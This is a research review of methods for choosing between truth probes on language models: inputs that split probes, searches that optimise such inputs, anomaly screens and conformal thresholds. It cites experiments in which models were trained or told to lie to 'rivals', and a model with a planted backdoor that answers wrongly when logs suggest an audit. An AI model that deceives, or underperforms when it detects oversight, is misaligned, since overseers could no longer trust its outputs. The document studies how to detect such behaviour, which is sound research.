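*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a system prompt states whether a flag is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. As with Alice's prompts in the quirky-model experiments, a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either the true value or the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to one.

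Reinforcement learning taught Gemma-2-9B to lie on every rival trial tested. A probe trained on ally trials and read at the final layer then scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the rival labels may not account for the whole gain. The activations clearly still contained the true value, though, so the first probe's low score is not enough to conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it.

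Jayabahu also compared two probes trained on ally trials from Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to deceive rivals. One probe was trained under the system prompt being tested and the other under a slightly different prompt. Both were perfect on new ally trials, but changing "ally" to "rival" was enough to split them, with scores of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Across all pairs of a rival trial whose flag is 1 and one whose flag is 0, the two probes must rank at least 90% in opposite orders.

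A screen fitted to ally trials might remove rival trials just because their prompts contain the word "rival". The detectors in the quirky-model experiments may have responded to the names in the prompt in a similar way.

The split doesn't occur in every model. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The game is very simple, and because the prompt states the value, the successful probe may only be detecting a retained copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models in that version reliably deceived rivals.

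### Fluent text with a weak truth signal

Truth probes can be unreliable even on plainly worded statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained a fair amount of information about truth, but in a direction the first probe had not learned. Scores dropped similarly in arithmetic, where probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements were also longer, so length may account for part of the drop.

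Two such probes would often split on a list of five cities, and a screen for unusual wording probably wouldn't remove it. Suppose the probes are right about 75% and 55% of statements and err independently. When they split, a single label would eliminate the better probe 29% of the time. Labelling five splits and keeping the probe that is right on most of them reduces that risk to about 15%. Eliminating a probe after one mistake is therefore risky even when every input is ordinary.

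The text around a statement also affects truth probes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those trained without the question. The comparison by Ying and colleagues shows that ordinary angles can be misleading, but some of the probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy sharply in particular layers. A reference set of bare statements may therefore poorly represent the same statements inside a question.

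### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that ordinary probes force every input into "true" or "false". To get statements that a model could not have learned about, they invented names from letter sequences common in real ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A standard probe gave high truth scores to some of these sentences. If two probes disagreed on one, there would be no correct label to check them against.

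Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative uses three linear classifiers, one each for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. The classifiers can use any token, not only the last. A further step turns their scores into three probabilities and uses held-out labelled statements to decide when the evidence is too weak for an answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models and report that activations carry a third signal, distinct from those for true and false.

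This probe could filter splitting inputs by whether the model seems to have grounds for a verdict rather than by how unusual the activation is. If the model has no information about Staakess, dropping the statement loses little, because the model has no belief for the candidates to track. A strange but meaningful question could pass if the model has grounds to judge it. The main risk is that the third classifier learns from its training examples to react to odd spellings, in which case it will also reject true statements about real drugs with unfamiliar names.

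How researchers label statements that are neither true nor false can create rival probes. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled some of these "neither" statements as true and retrained the probe on the same activations. The boundary moved most when the relabelled statements were about invented things and less when they came from well-known fiction. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same procedure and also applies it to the models' own judgements.

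Probes can also split on fiction because researchers label it differently. Ying and colleagues label "Peter Pan can fly" as true, whereas Dies and colleagues treat claims from fiction as neither true nor false. Probes trained under these two conventions could split on that sentence, and labelling it would only show which convention the labeller prefers.

### Natural splits as a test set

Odd wording makes probe readings less reliable, which is a reason to screen for it. But plain text can also split probes. Sentences with "not" and prompts from a rival cause disagreement between probes that would agree on any ordinary statement of the original kind. Researchers know why the probes disagree on these inputs, so they could use them to measure a screen's false alarms. No one appears to have done this yet.

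Researchers would fit the screen to texts on which two probes agree, set a 99th-percentile threshold, and count how many naturally occurring texts that split the probes exceed it. The test set of negated city statements used by Poulis and colleagues has 478 sentences. If the screen flagged 20% of them, the standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points, small enough to distinguish that rate from the 1% expected for ordinary text.

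Inputs that split two probes have to lie far from the reference set only if the probes agree closely on that set. The probe for expectation-inverted lying and a probe for ordinary facts disagree on much everyday text, so a screen would easily pass inputs that split them. Two probes that agree on every ally trial and split on rival trials would make a harder test.

Researchers would also need texts that share the new feature but don't split the probes, such as the lists of five cities on which both probes give the same answer. If the screen flags these lists as often as the ones that split the probes, it is reacting to the length or format of the list. Those flags would still be false alarms, but a broader reference set might prevent them.

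Natural splits come only from differences that people already understand and can label. Questions that only a stronger-than-human model can judge may lie further from the reference set, so the test could understate how often a screen would discard them.

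## Inputs found by optimisation

Researchers could look for unanticipated differences between truth probes by using an optimiser to write text that splits them. No published study appears to have tested an anomaly screen on such text. The nearest evidence comes from searches with other targets inside language models, and from experiments in which people judged images generated to make vision models disagree.

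### What the search would maximise

An obvious objective is the difference between two probes' sums. But probes A and B could have sums of 9 and 1, a difference of 8, and both call the statement true. Sums of 2 and −2 differ by only 4, yet they split the probes. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, met the same problem with image classifiers and solved it by maximising a minimum. For two truth probes, their formula reduces to

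min(p_A, 1 − p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probes' scores for "true". The sums of 9 and 1 give 0.27, and the sums of 2 and −2 give 0.88. Golan and colleagues accepted an image as controversial at 0.75 or more, which here would mean that A scores the text at 0.75 or higher and B at 0.25 or lower. A further search with the roles reversed would look for texts that A calls false and B calls true.

With only this objective, the search would probably return gibberish, because nothing in the formula favors readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for unnatural wording. ("Dreaming" is an older name for generating images that strongly excite some part of a vision model.) Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a text t that maximises

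f(t) − λH(t)

where f is the quantity of interest, H is the text's average cross-entropy (the logarithm of its perplexity), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one text has f = 8 and H = 9, and another has f = 5 and H = 4. With λ = 1, they score −1 and 1, so the more natural text wins. With λ = 0.1, they score 7.1 and 4.6, and the stranger text wins. Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so EPO uses eight values at once and keeps the best text for each.

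### One token at a time

An optimiser can't change a word in small steps, as it can a pixel's brightness, so EPO uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens. It starts with eight random texts of 12 tokens each. For every position in a text, it uses the gradient to estimate which tokens would raise the objective most, and keeps the top 512. It then makes 32 variants of each text, each with one token swapped for a shortlisted one, and runs the model on all 256 variants to see which swaps raised the objective. After 300 rounds, which take about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, it has tried 76,800 variants.

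The search often gets stuck. In 60 runs on the same neuron (a single unit inside the model), the highest activation that EPO reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One failed search would therefore be poor evidence that two truth probes agree everywhere.

Swapping single tokens may also favor artifacts. A meaningful split might need two words to change, such as the name of a drug and the disease it treats, with no gain until both are in place, but one odd token could widen the gap immediately. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) saw a similar limitation in *ContextBench* when they searched for passwords that switch on planted behavior in a language model. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a password of two or three tokens.

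### Is an optimiser better than a large pile of text?

The difference between two linear probes is itself a direction in activation space, so experiments on other directions are relevant. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, and searched for texts whose activations lay as far along them as possible. They compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text.

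EPO did better than the scan when its texts could be as strange as it liked, but slightly worse when counting only texts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the top of the normal range for 12-token texts. Most of EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from unnatural text. This supports scanning ordinary text first, although the scan may do worse on candidate probes, whose gap hardly varies on ordinary text.

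EPO did better on a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for ordinary text, it reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than natural text did. It also found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example". These odd strings help to explain what the neuron responds to. A splitting input of this kind could likewise show which words one probe relies on, but a strict screen might reject it.

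### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues built the largest test of such searches, with 715 tasks. In 205, the goal is to write fluent text that strongly activates a given sparse-autoencoder feature. In another 500, it is to rewrite a sentence in a short story so that the model predicts a different next word. The remaining ten use models with planted behavior that appears only after a certain trigger.

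They also made two changes to EPO. EPO-Assist has GPT-4o propose more natural versions of the current texts every 50 rounds. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the target, along with a random selection of the others, and has a second language model fill in the gaps.

The table gives results for 102 features of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. An activation of 1 is meant to equal the feature's highest activation on a sample of training text. The averages include only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range that Graham and colleagues accepted as fluent.

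| Method | Average activation | Outputs in the accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search without a fluency penalty | 2.11 | 124 of 306 (41%) |
| EPO | 3.11 | 754 of 838 (90%) |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 811 of 948 (86%) |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 831 of 968 (86%) |
| GPT-4o, shown examples and a description | 0.45 | 261 of 612 (43%) |
| Strongest examples from training text | 0.85 | 803 of 1,011 (79%) |

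The activation figures are rough. One example from training text scored 35, which shouldn't happen if 1 is the maximum. Counting the features on which one method scores higher than another avoids some of this problem. EPO-Inpainting beat the training examples on 97% of features and plain EPO on 60%.

Within a single search, texts with a stronger effect are usually less fluent. When Thompson and colleagues searched for text that makes "dog" the next word, a fairly readable line with a perplexity of 91 gave "dog" a lead of 0.97 over the runner-up in the model's raw output scores. The text that raised the lead to 4.62 had a perplexity of 18,840. But in ContextBench, the search without a fluency penalty reached lower activations than EPO even when Graham and colleagues counted all outputs, fluent or not (2.18 against 3.33), possibly because it improves only one text at a time and so gets stuck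 more often. When the target was a feature's average activation over the whole text instead of its peak, the search without a penalty beat each version of EPO on most features.

The accepted range is also wide. Its upper limit, a cross-entropy of 9, corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, so some outputs classed as fluent must be very strange. The lower limit can exclude good writing. More than half of GPT-4o's outputs fell outside the range, probably because they were too predictable.

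On the stories, GPT-4o beat EPO 87.5% of the time. It had an advantage because its instructions named the target word, which the searches used only through gradients. Still, if researchers suspect that one probe tracks human opinion, asking a language model for statements that people get wrong may work better than a search, especially with models newer than GPT-4o. A search is more useful when researchers have no hypothesis about how the probes differ.

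The searches also took shortcuts. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the model was supposed to call the plan "rash", but EPO produced a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which suggested the skin condition instead. EPO inserted the target word itself in eight of 20 sampled stories. A search for inputs that split probes could similarly find a word that sets off one probe regardless of what the sentence claims. Anomaly detection may not catch this, since the word can be ordinary.

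One of their experiments resembled a search on truth probes. They trained a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever a system log suggested an audit. When they searched for text that made wrong answers more likely, they never found anything resembling such a log. They then trained a linear probe to recognise the logs and used its direction as the search target. The resulting texts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers almost every time. A search along a probe's direction can therefore find meaningful text, but this probe was trained on labelled examples of the trigger, and the experiment included no rival probe or anomaly screen.

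### Can a detector recognise optimised inputs?

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied garbled prompts that a search had tuned to produce nearly the same outputs as a natural prompt. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", the search produced a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". The garbled prompts used rarer tokens than natural ones. Classifiers given a few numbers from the last token's activation could tell the two apart with high accuracy.

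This is encouraging for a screen, although these classifiers had labelled examples of both kinds. However, the same type of classifier did little better than chance at telling natural prompts from random ones, which ought to be easy. The classifiers may have picked up something specific to the optimiser instead of strangeness in general.

A prompt with a recognisable activation can still be meaningful. Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activation values to zero and found that this disrupted natural and garbled prompts to a similar degree in most layers. The garbled prompts produced unusual activations but had much the same effect on the model's output as ordinary sentences. A garbled input that splits the probes could therefore reflect a real difference between them, although researchers would struggle to label the input.

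They also found that punctuation was often the most influential token, typically at the end of the prompt, where many truth probes read. So a splitting search should probably keep the final full stop fixed, so that it can't split the probes just by changing the token they read.

EleutherAI tested an unsupervised detector on optimised inputs, but the inputs were adversarial images. These have been altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier get them wrong. In a standard classifier, the Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. In a classifier trained to resist such alterations, it did no better than chance, and attribution patching did marginally better.

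A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 can still miss most adversarial images. If normal and adversarial scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of normal images would catch only about 13% of adversarial ones, and a threshold that flags 10% of normal images would catch about 46%.

Anomaly detection may have failed on the resistant classifier because an alteration that fools that classifier may have to make the image look more like another class, which leaves the activations closer to normal. An alteration that fools a standard classifier, by contrast, can push its activations somewhere unusual. EleutherAI did not test this explanation, and the experiment was exploratory. If something similar holds for truth probes, a screen would work best on probes that are easy to split with meaningless inputs. It would help less with probes that are harder to split, but the splits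 found for those might also be more meaningful.

### Letting people judge the disagreements

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte wanted to know which vision models classify images as humans do. Accurate models agree on nearly all ordinary images, so the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until one model classified the image as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. They kept these strange images and had people label them. In the main experiment, 30 people rated 720 of the images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, giving a probability for each possible digit. Participants could also say that an image contained no digit.

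Most of the nine models had learned only to sort images into classes. When two of these disagreed about an image, people usually couldn't recognise it, and their ratings disagreed with both models. This happened even with a model whose training had included pictures that weren't digits. When one of the two models had also learned what each digit looks like, for example by learning to generate it, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and people agreed with that model. A second experiment, with small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave broadly similar results. No model in either experiment predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

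On the ordinary handwritten digits alone, the models trained only as classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative model that ranked first overall. An anomaly screen fitted to those digits would probably have removed many of the synthetic images, and with them the evidence that changed the ranking.

The argument for labelling everything is that two models that disagree can't both be right. For truth probes, this holds only if the text makes a claim. Golan and colleagues wanted to know how models respond to any image a person might see, so "no digit here" was a useful answer. For truth probes, labelling an artifact could rule out the right candidate. A quick first step would be to ask people only whether each text makes a clear claim, and to save the trusted labels for the texts that do.

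Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, used the same approach on text. They compared nine language models with the judgments of 100 English speakers, who chose which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to encounter. The models predicted people's choices about equally well on random pairs of sentences from Reddit, but selecting Reddit pairs on which two models disagreed was enough to reveal many clear differences. Swapping words to create new disagreements separated the models even further, with the weakest falling well below chance.

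### Screening after the search or inside it

Researchers could run the search without a penalty and then drop the texts with high anomaly scores, or they could subtract the anomaly score from the objective so that the search avoids anomalous activations from the start. The second option should waste less effort. In ContextBench, 90% of EPO's outputs fell in the accepted fluency range, compared with 41% for the search without a penalty. Those figures measure fluency, though, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison with an activation-based score.

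Image researchers have also designed the search to favour natural-looking inputs. *DiG-IN* (2023) steers an image generator towards realistic pictures on which two classifiers disagree. These pictures show, for instance, that classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes rely more on shape.

The drawback is that a low anomaly score is then weaker evidence that an input is not an artifact. Suppose a detector misses one artifact in 1,000. If a free search returns 200 artifacts, the detector will probably catch them all. But a search like EPO tries 76,800 variants. If every one were an artifact and the detector's errors were independent, it would miss about 77, and a search that includes the anomaly score would tend to keep those. Real variants resemble one another, so this number is only illustrative.

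The toy model has the same problem. The question that people get wrong, at x = 2 and y = −3, gives probe A a sum of 2 and probe B a sum of −1, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 36.9. A text at x = 1 and y = −2 gives sums of 1 and −1, and its squared distance is only 16.2. The weaker verdict is equally strong for both, so a search that penalises distance would select the text over the question, whether or not the text means anything.

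Golan, Siegelman and colleagues used a language model's probability as a measure of fluency and found that optimised sentences could score well on it without being natural. They altered natural sentences to make them less probable under one model while keeping them at least as probable as the originals under a second. One search turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". People consistently preferred the originals, even when the second model was one of the strongest.

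In ContextBench, by contrast, five people rated the fluency of 80 texts, and their ratings correlated at 0.94 with fluency as measured by cross-entropy. The two findings are compatible, because cross-entropy can separate readable text from gibberish across a wide range and still overstate the fluency of a sentence that a search has optimised to score well on it.

Detectors that catch ordinary anomalies can fail on inputs optimised to evade them, and EleutherAI did not test its image detectors on such inputs. Keeping one detector out of the optimisation objective for a final check would help, but it should be of a different kind from those in the objective, since most activation-based detectors failed in the same cases on the quirky models.

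A reasonable compromise is to include the fluency penalty in the search and apply the anomaly score only afterwards. If the search exploits the fluency penalty, people can usually tell by reading the text. They can't check an activation this way, so it makes sense to keep the search from optimising against the anomaly detector.

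## New but meaningful text: how often it is flagged and what that costs

Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection in text provide the closest measurements of how detectors treat subjects missing from the reference set. Many of these benchmarks count a sensible request on a new topic as an anomaly, so flagging such a request is correct on the benchmark but would be a false alarm in a truth-probe screen.

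### When a new topic counts as an anomaly

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, one of the standard benchmarks. It has 22,500 short requests to a digital assistant, sorted into 150 kinds, such as moving money between accounts or telling a joke. Another 1,200 requests are "out of scope", meaning that users might reasonably make them but the assistant has no function for them. Examples include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Crowd workers wrote both the supported and the out-of-scope requests, so the two are similar in style.

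An assistant with 150 functions should catch requests that fit none of them, because any function it chose would be wrong. For Larson and colleagues, the caught requests were also useful because they show developers which functions to add next. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes the same aim for most of the field, that a classifier should reject inputs whose meaning falls outside its categories. But a truth probe's categories are "true" and "false", and a statement on a new topic can still belong to one of them.

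In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues published tests of two detectors: the Mahalanobis distance and their own typicality detector, which uses a small generative model of activations. On CLINC150, they fitted the detectors only to supported requests and tested whether out-of-scope requests scored higher. On SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, they fitted the detectors only to those sentences and tested whether sentences from other collections scored higher. The table gives the AUROCs.

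| Language model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, typicality | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

These AUROCs convert roughly into flagging rates if normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width. With Qwen3-4B and the Mahalanobis distance, a threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores would flag about 31% of the out-of-scope requests and 51% of the sentences from other collections. At the 95th percentile, it would flag 58% and 76%. With BERT, the 99th-percentile threshold would flag only about 12% of the out-of-scope requests. Better language models may therefore make this kind of false alarm more common, although the SST results don't show this trend.

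These figures are only a rough guide to screening inputs for truth probes. The requests were not chosen for splitting two probes, and a reference set of film reviews is narrower than a sensible screen would use.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried a similar screen on an AI assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They wanted to reject harmful requests without training on any, so they fitted a detector to the activations of ordinary requests for help. They scored each new request by its Mahalanobis distance from those activations, minus a version of that distance that ignores correlations between the numbers in an activation. The score separated harmful requests from helpful ones with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the largest, 52-billion-parameter model.

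Bai and colleagues suggested that the method could also flag "strange or off-topic requests". They saw an advantage in the detector not depending on particular harmful content, but this also means it can't distinguish a harmful request from an equally unusual harmless one. The test compared only harmful and helpful requests, so it didn't measure how often the detector flags unusual harmless ones.

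Showing the detector ten harmful requests raised its AUROC to 0.94. By the same bell-curve conversion, it would then catch about 45% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, up from 19%. A model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86 with ten examples, about the same as the largest model without any. A truth-probe screen might also improve with as few as ten example artifacts, which would be easy to collect.

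### Unfamiliar text that the model handles well

One argument for a broad screen is that a model's activations may be unreliable on unfamiliar text, so dropping it loses little. In *Rainproof*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) tested a similar assumption in machine translation. They set each detector to remove about 20% of familiar sentences, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it removed and how well the model translated the rest. They measured translation quality mainly with BLEU, which gives higher scores to translations that more closely match a human one.

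When the unfamiliar sentences came from new fields, such as medicine and parliamentary debate, the model translated them almost as well (BLEU 43.3) as familiar ones (BLEU 46.9). Filtering by Mahalanobis distance still removed 62.7% of the sentences from new fields, and it did not improve the average translation, since the sentences it kept scored 43.1.

The BLEU score was only 18.3 on unfamiliar sentences in a language the model had not learned, such as Catalan for a Spanish model. Filtering by Mahalanobis distance removed 60.1% of these sentences, so it removed similar shares of the text the model handled well and the text it handled badly. Another detector, which compared the model's word predictions with those for familiar sentences, removed 63.1% of the sentences from new fields. This lowered the BLEU score of the rest to 37.4, so the detector had mostly removed sentences the model translated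 well.

A score based only on how spread out the model's word predictions were, with no reference set, did better. It raised the BLEU score on new fields to 46.2. On unfamiliar languages, it removed 83.2% of sentences and raised BLEU on the rest to 33.6. For truth probes, the closest equivalent would be a check on whether the model has grounds for a verdict, as in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe.

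Other studies found a similar mismatch. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested classifiers of radar images and found that the degree of anomaly was not well correlated with classification performance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports that classifiers trained on SST film reviews did better on Yelp reviews, probably because these were longer and gave more clues to the writer's opinion. A detector that flagged the Yelp reviews would score well on the benchmark but discard the easier text.

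Researchers could try to distinguish kinds of novelty instead of using one score for all of them. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) separates a change of background, such as from film reviews to book reviews, from a change of meaning, such as an input from a category absent from training. The smoothness detector in the 2023 paper, which measures how activations change from one layer to the next, was better than the other methods at detecting a change of background but did poorly on a change of meaning. That could be useful for truth probes, because a screen should let new meanings pass, but the detector might also reject a familiar claim in an unfamiliar style.

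*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also argues for identifying the kind of change. It puts adversarial alterations in the same broad group as changes of background or camera, but stresses that each group needs finer distinctions. A truth-probe screen would need one of those distinctions to separate a strange string from an ordinary statement in an unfamiliar format.

### Questions beyond human judgment

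The false alarms could matter most for questions that only a stronger-than-human model can judge. In Burns's proposal, these are the best questions for distinguishing the model's belief from human opinion. But they may also look the least like the reference set, because its trusted answers come mostly from questions that people can judge.

A hard question can use ordinary words. "Lagos will have more inhabitants than Tokyo in 2060" is as plain as "Lagos had fewer inhabitants than Tokyo in 1960", although nobody can yet be sure about the first. A perplexity check would probably pass both, but an activation-based screen might treat them differently, since the model could represent how hard a question is. The population questions given to the quirky models all had the same wording, and the activations still differed between small and large cities, though the answers differed too.

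The size of the split also affects the reply. In Burns's example, the human-opinion probe is undecided. If its sum is therefore 0 and the belief probe's sum is 3, their scores are 0.5 and 0.95. The gap between the sums has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the toy model, so this split adds 36 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, while sums of 3 and −3 would add 144. A screen that uses the full activation would barely detect the smaller split.

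However, the search might miss these questions, because it looks for texts that one probe scores as very likely true and the other as very likely false. A text with scores of 0.95 and 0.5 gets only 0.5 on the search objective, below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. The search would find questions on which people are confidently wrong but not those on which they have no opinion. To find those too, researchers would have to accept any text for which one probe's score is near 0 or 1 and the other's is near 0.5.

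An experiment could test the reply. Researchers would write pairs of statements matched for length, vocabulary and sentence pattern, one that most people can judge and one that only specialists can. Each group would need equal numbers of true and false statements. A screen whose threshold is set to flag 1% of separate easy statements should flag about 1% of the easy group. If it also flagged 1% of 500 specialist statements, the reply would look strong for that model, while a rate of 10% would be clear evidence against it.

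Specialist questions are an imperfect substitute for questions beyond human judgment, because the model has probably read text by the specialists. Repeating the test with school-level, graduate and research questions would show whether false alarms increase with difficulty. A steady increase would be a reason to expect more false alarms on questions that humans can't judge, while a flat trend would be mildly reassuring.

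### What a screen does to fifty labels

Whether these false alarms are worth accepting depends on how many artifacts the screen removes. All the rates in this example are assumptions. A search returns 1,000 splitting inputs, and researchers can get trusted labels for 50 of them, which they choose at random.

| | Artifacts | Familiar and meaningful | Novel and meaningful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
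| Found by the search | 700 | 240 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Share flagged | 80% | 10% | 40% | 61% |
| Left after the screen | 140 | 216 | 36 | 392 |
| Expected labels without the screen | 35.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 50 |
| Expected labels with the screen | 17.9 | 27.6 | 4.6 | 50 |

The screen raises the number of labels used on meaningful inputs from 15 to about 32. It discards 24 of the 60 novel inputs, but the number of labels used on novel inputs still rises from 3 to 4.6 because the remaining ones make up a larger share of a smaller pool.

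This holds as long as the screen flags novel inputs at a lower rate than the other 940 inputs, of which it flags 584, or about 62%. If it also flagged 62% of the novel inputs, they would still make up 6% of the pool, and researchers would still expect three novel labels. If it flagged novel inputs at a higher rate, with the other rates fixed, researchers would expect fewer than three.

The benchmark estimates lie on both sides of this limit, so it is within the range of plausible results. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the detector on Qwen3-4B would flag 31% or 51% of new text, and at the 95th percentile, 58% or 76%. These figures can't simply replace the assumed 40%, because moving the threshold would change the other rates too.

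The break-even rate is lower when the search returns fewer artifacts, as it might with a fluency penalty. Suppose there are 300 artifacts, 560 familiar inputs and 140 novel ones, and the screen flags the same share of each as before. It leaves 60 artifacts, 504 familiar inputs and 84 novel ones. The expected number of labels spent on meaningful inputs rises from 35 to about 45, but the number spent on novel inputs falls from 7 to 6.5. The break-even rate is now about 34%, and the screen flags 40% of novel inputs, so a screen that was useful for a crude search can become harmful after the search improves.

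Discarding flagged inputs also does more harm when the labelling budget is larger. In the original example, labelling 600 random inputs would reach 36 novel cases, as many as the screen leaves in total. With more than 600 labels, researchers would reach more novel cases without the screen. With only 50 labels, how the lost cases differ from the remaining ones matters more than how many are lost.

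### A winner chosen on familiar splits

The 24 lost cases are probably the most unusual of the 60. Researchers then choose a probe using mostly familiar inputs that split the probes, and apply it to unfamiliar questions, where a different probe may be better. More labels don't remove this bias if they all come from inputs that passed the screen.

Suppose probe A tracks the model's belief and probe B tracks human opinion, as in the toy model. Exactly one probe is right on each meaningful split. A is right on only 40% of splits about familiar subjects, because people know the answers well and A makes some errors. On novel subjects, where people are often mistaken, A is right on 90% of splits.

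Without the screen, researchers expect 12 familiar labels and three novel ones. Probe A would be right on 7.5 of the 15, so the two probes would tie on average. With the screen, they expect 27.6 familiar labels and 4.6 novel ones, and A would be right on about 15.2 of 32.1, or 47%. There are more novel labels than before, but the screen has raised the ratio of familiar to novel inputs from 4:1 to 6:1, which gives probe B a slight lead. If researchers chose B for novel questions, it would be wrong on 90% of the splits.

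Scoring the probes separately on familiar and novel inputs avoids much of this problem. With five novel labels, A would be right on most of them more than 99% of the time, if it has an independent 90% chance of being right on each. Researchers could use the anomaly score to decide which inputs count as novel, and therefore how to interpret their labels, rather than to decide which inputs to label.

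Even separate scoring gives no information about the 24 cases that the screen removed. Survey statisticians can give more weight to members of an underrepresented group, but not if the sample contains none. Probes that behave alike on the 36 remaining cases might behave differently on the removed ones, so researchers would need labels for at least a few flagged inputs.

### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold gives a formal limit on how often a screen flags ordinary text, so it might seem to offer protection against these losses. It compares a new text's anomaly score with the scores of calibration texts, which are ordinary texts that researchers didn't use to fit the detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this method. If there are n calibration texts and k of them score at least as high as the new one, the conformal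 p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 calibration texts score at least as high as the new text, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A screen that flags every text with a p-value of 0.01 or less will flag at most 1% of ordinary texts on average. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, but with only 50 calibration texts, the p-value cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, so the screen would flag nothing.

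The average covers possible calibration sets as well as new texts, so a team with an unlucky set can have a higher false-alarm rate. If the screen flags any text that scores above all 99 calibration texts, about 14% of teams would have a false-alarm rate above 2%. Bates and colleagues provide a stricter method whose limit on false alarms holds for a chosen share of teams, such as 95%, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

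Neither version protects meaningful novel inputs from being flagged, because the method treats them as outliers to detect. In the example, the screen flags 608 inputs, of which 24 are familiar and meaningful and 24 are novel and meaningful. The error rate among flagged inputs is about 4% if only the familiar ones count as mistakes, and about 8% if the novel ones count too. Bates and colleagues also show how to limit the share of familiar inputs among those flagged, but that limit doesn't cover meaningful novel inputs.

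The guarantee also fails for inputs found by search, even if they are ordinary text. It requires the new text and the calibration texts to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely, as with random draws from one source. If researchers scan 100,000 ordinary sentences, about 1,000 will exceed a 99th-percentile threshold. If they then keep the 500 that split two probes most strongly, many of those could come from the 1,000, because a large split adds to an activation's distance. The 1% rate applies to sentences picked at random, so it need not hold for these 500. A search that penalises the anomaly score has the opposite problem, because it selects artifacts that fall below the threshold.

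Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, address a similar difficulty in protein engineering. An engineer measures some proteins, trains a model on them and uses the model to propose a better one. The new protein isn't a random draw, and its selection depends on the same data that the engineer would use to estimate the model's error. Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting each protein by

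v(x) = (density of x under the search) / (density of x in the original data)

The method requires this ratio and assumes that the search doesn't change how a protein's structure determines its properties. It can't handle proteins that the search might propose but the original source could never produce. Truth-probe researchers would have trouble computing the ratio, because an optimiser that swaps tokens doesn't output the probability of producing each text. They also couldn't use the method for off-manifold artifacts, which lie outside the range of ordinary text.

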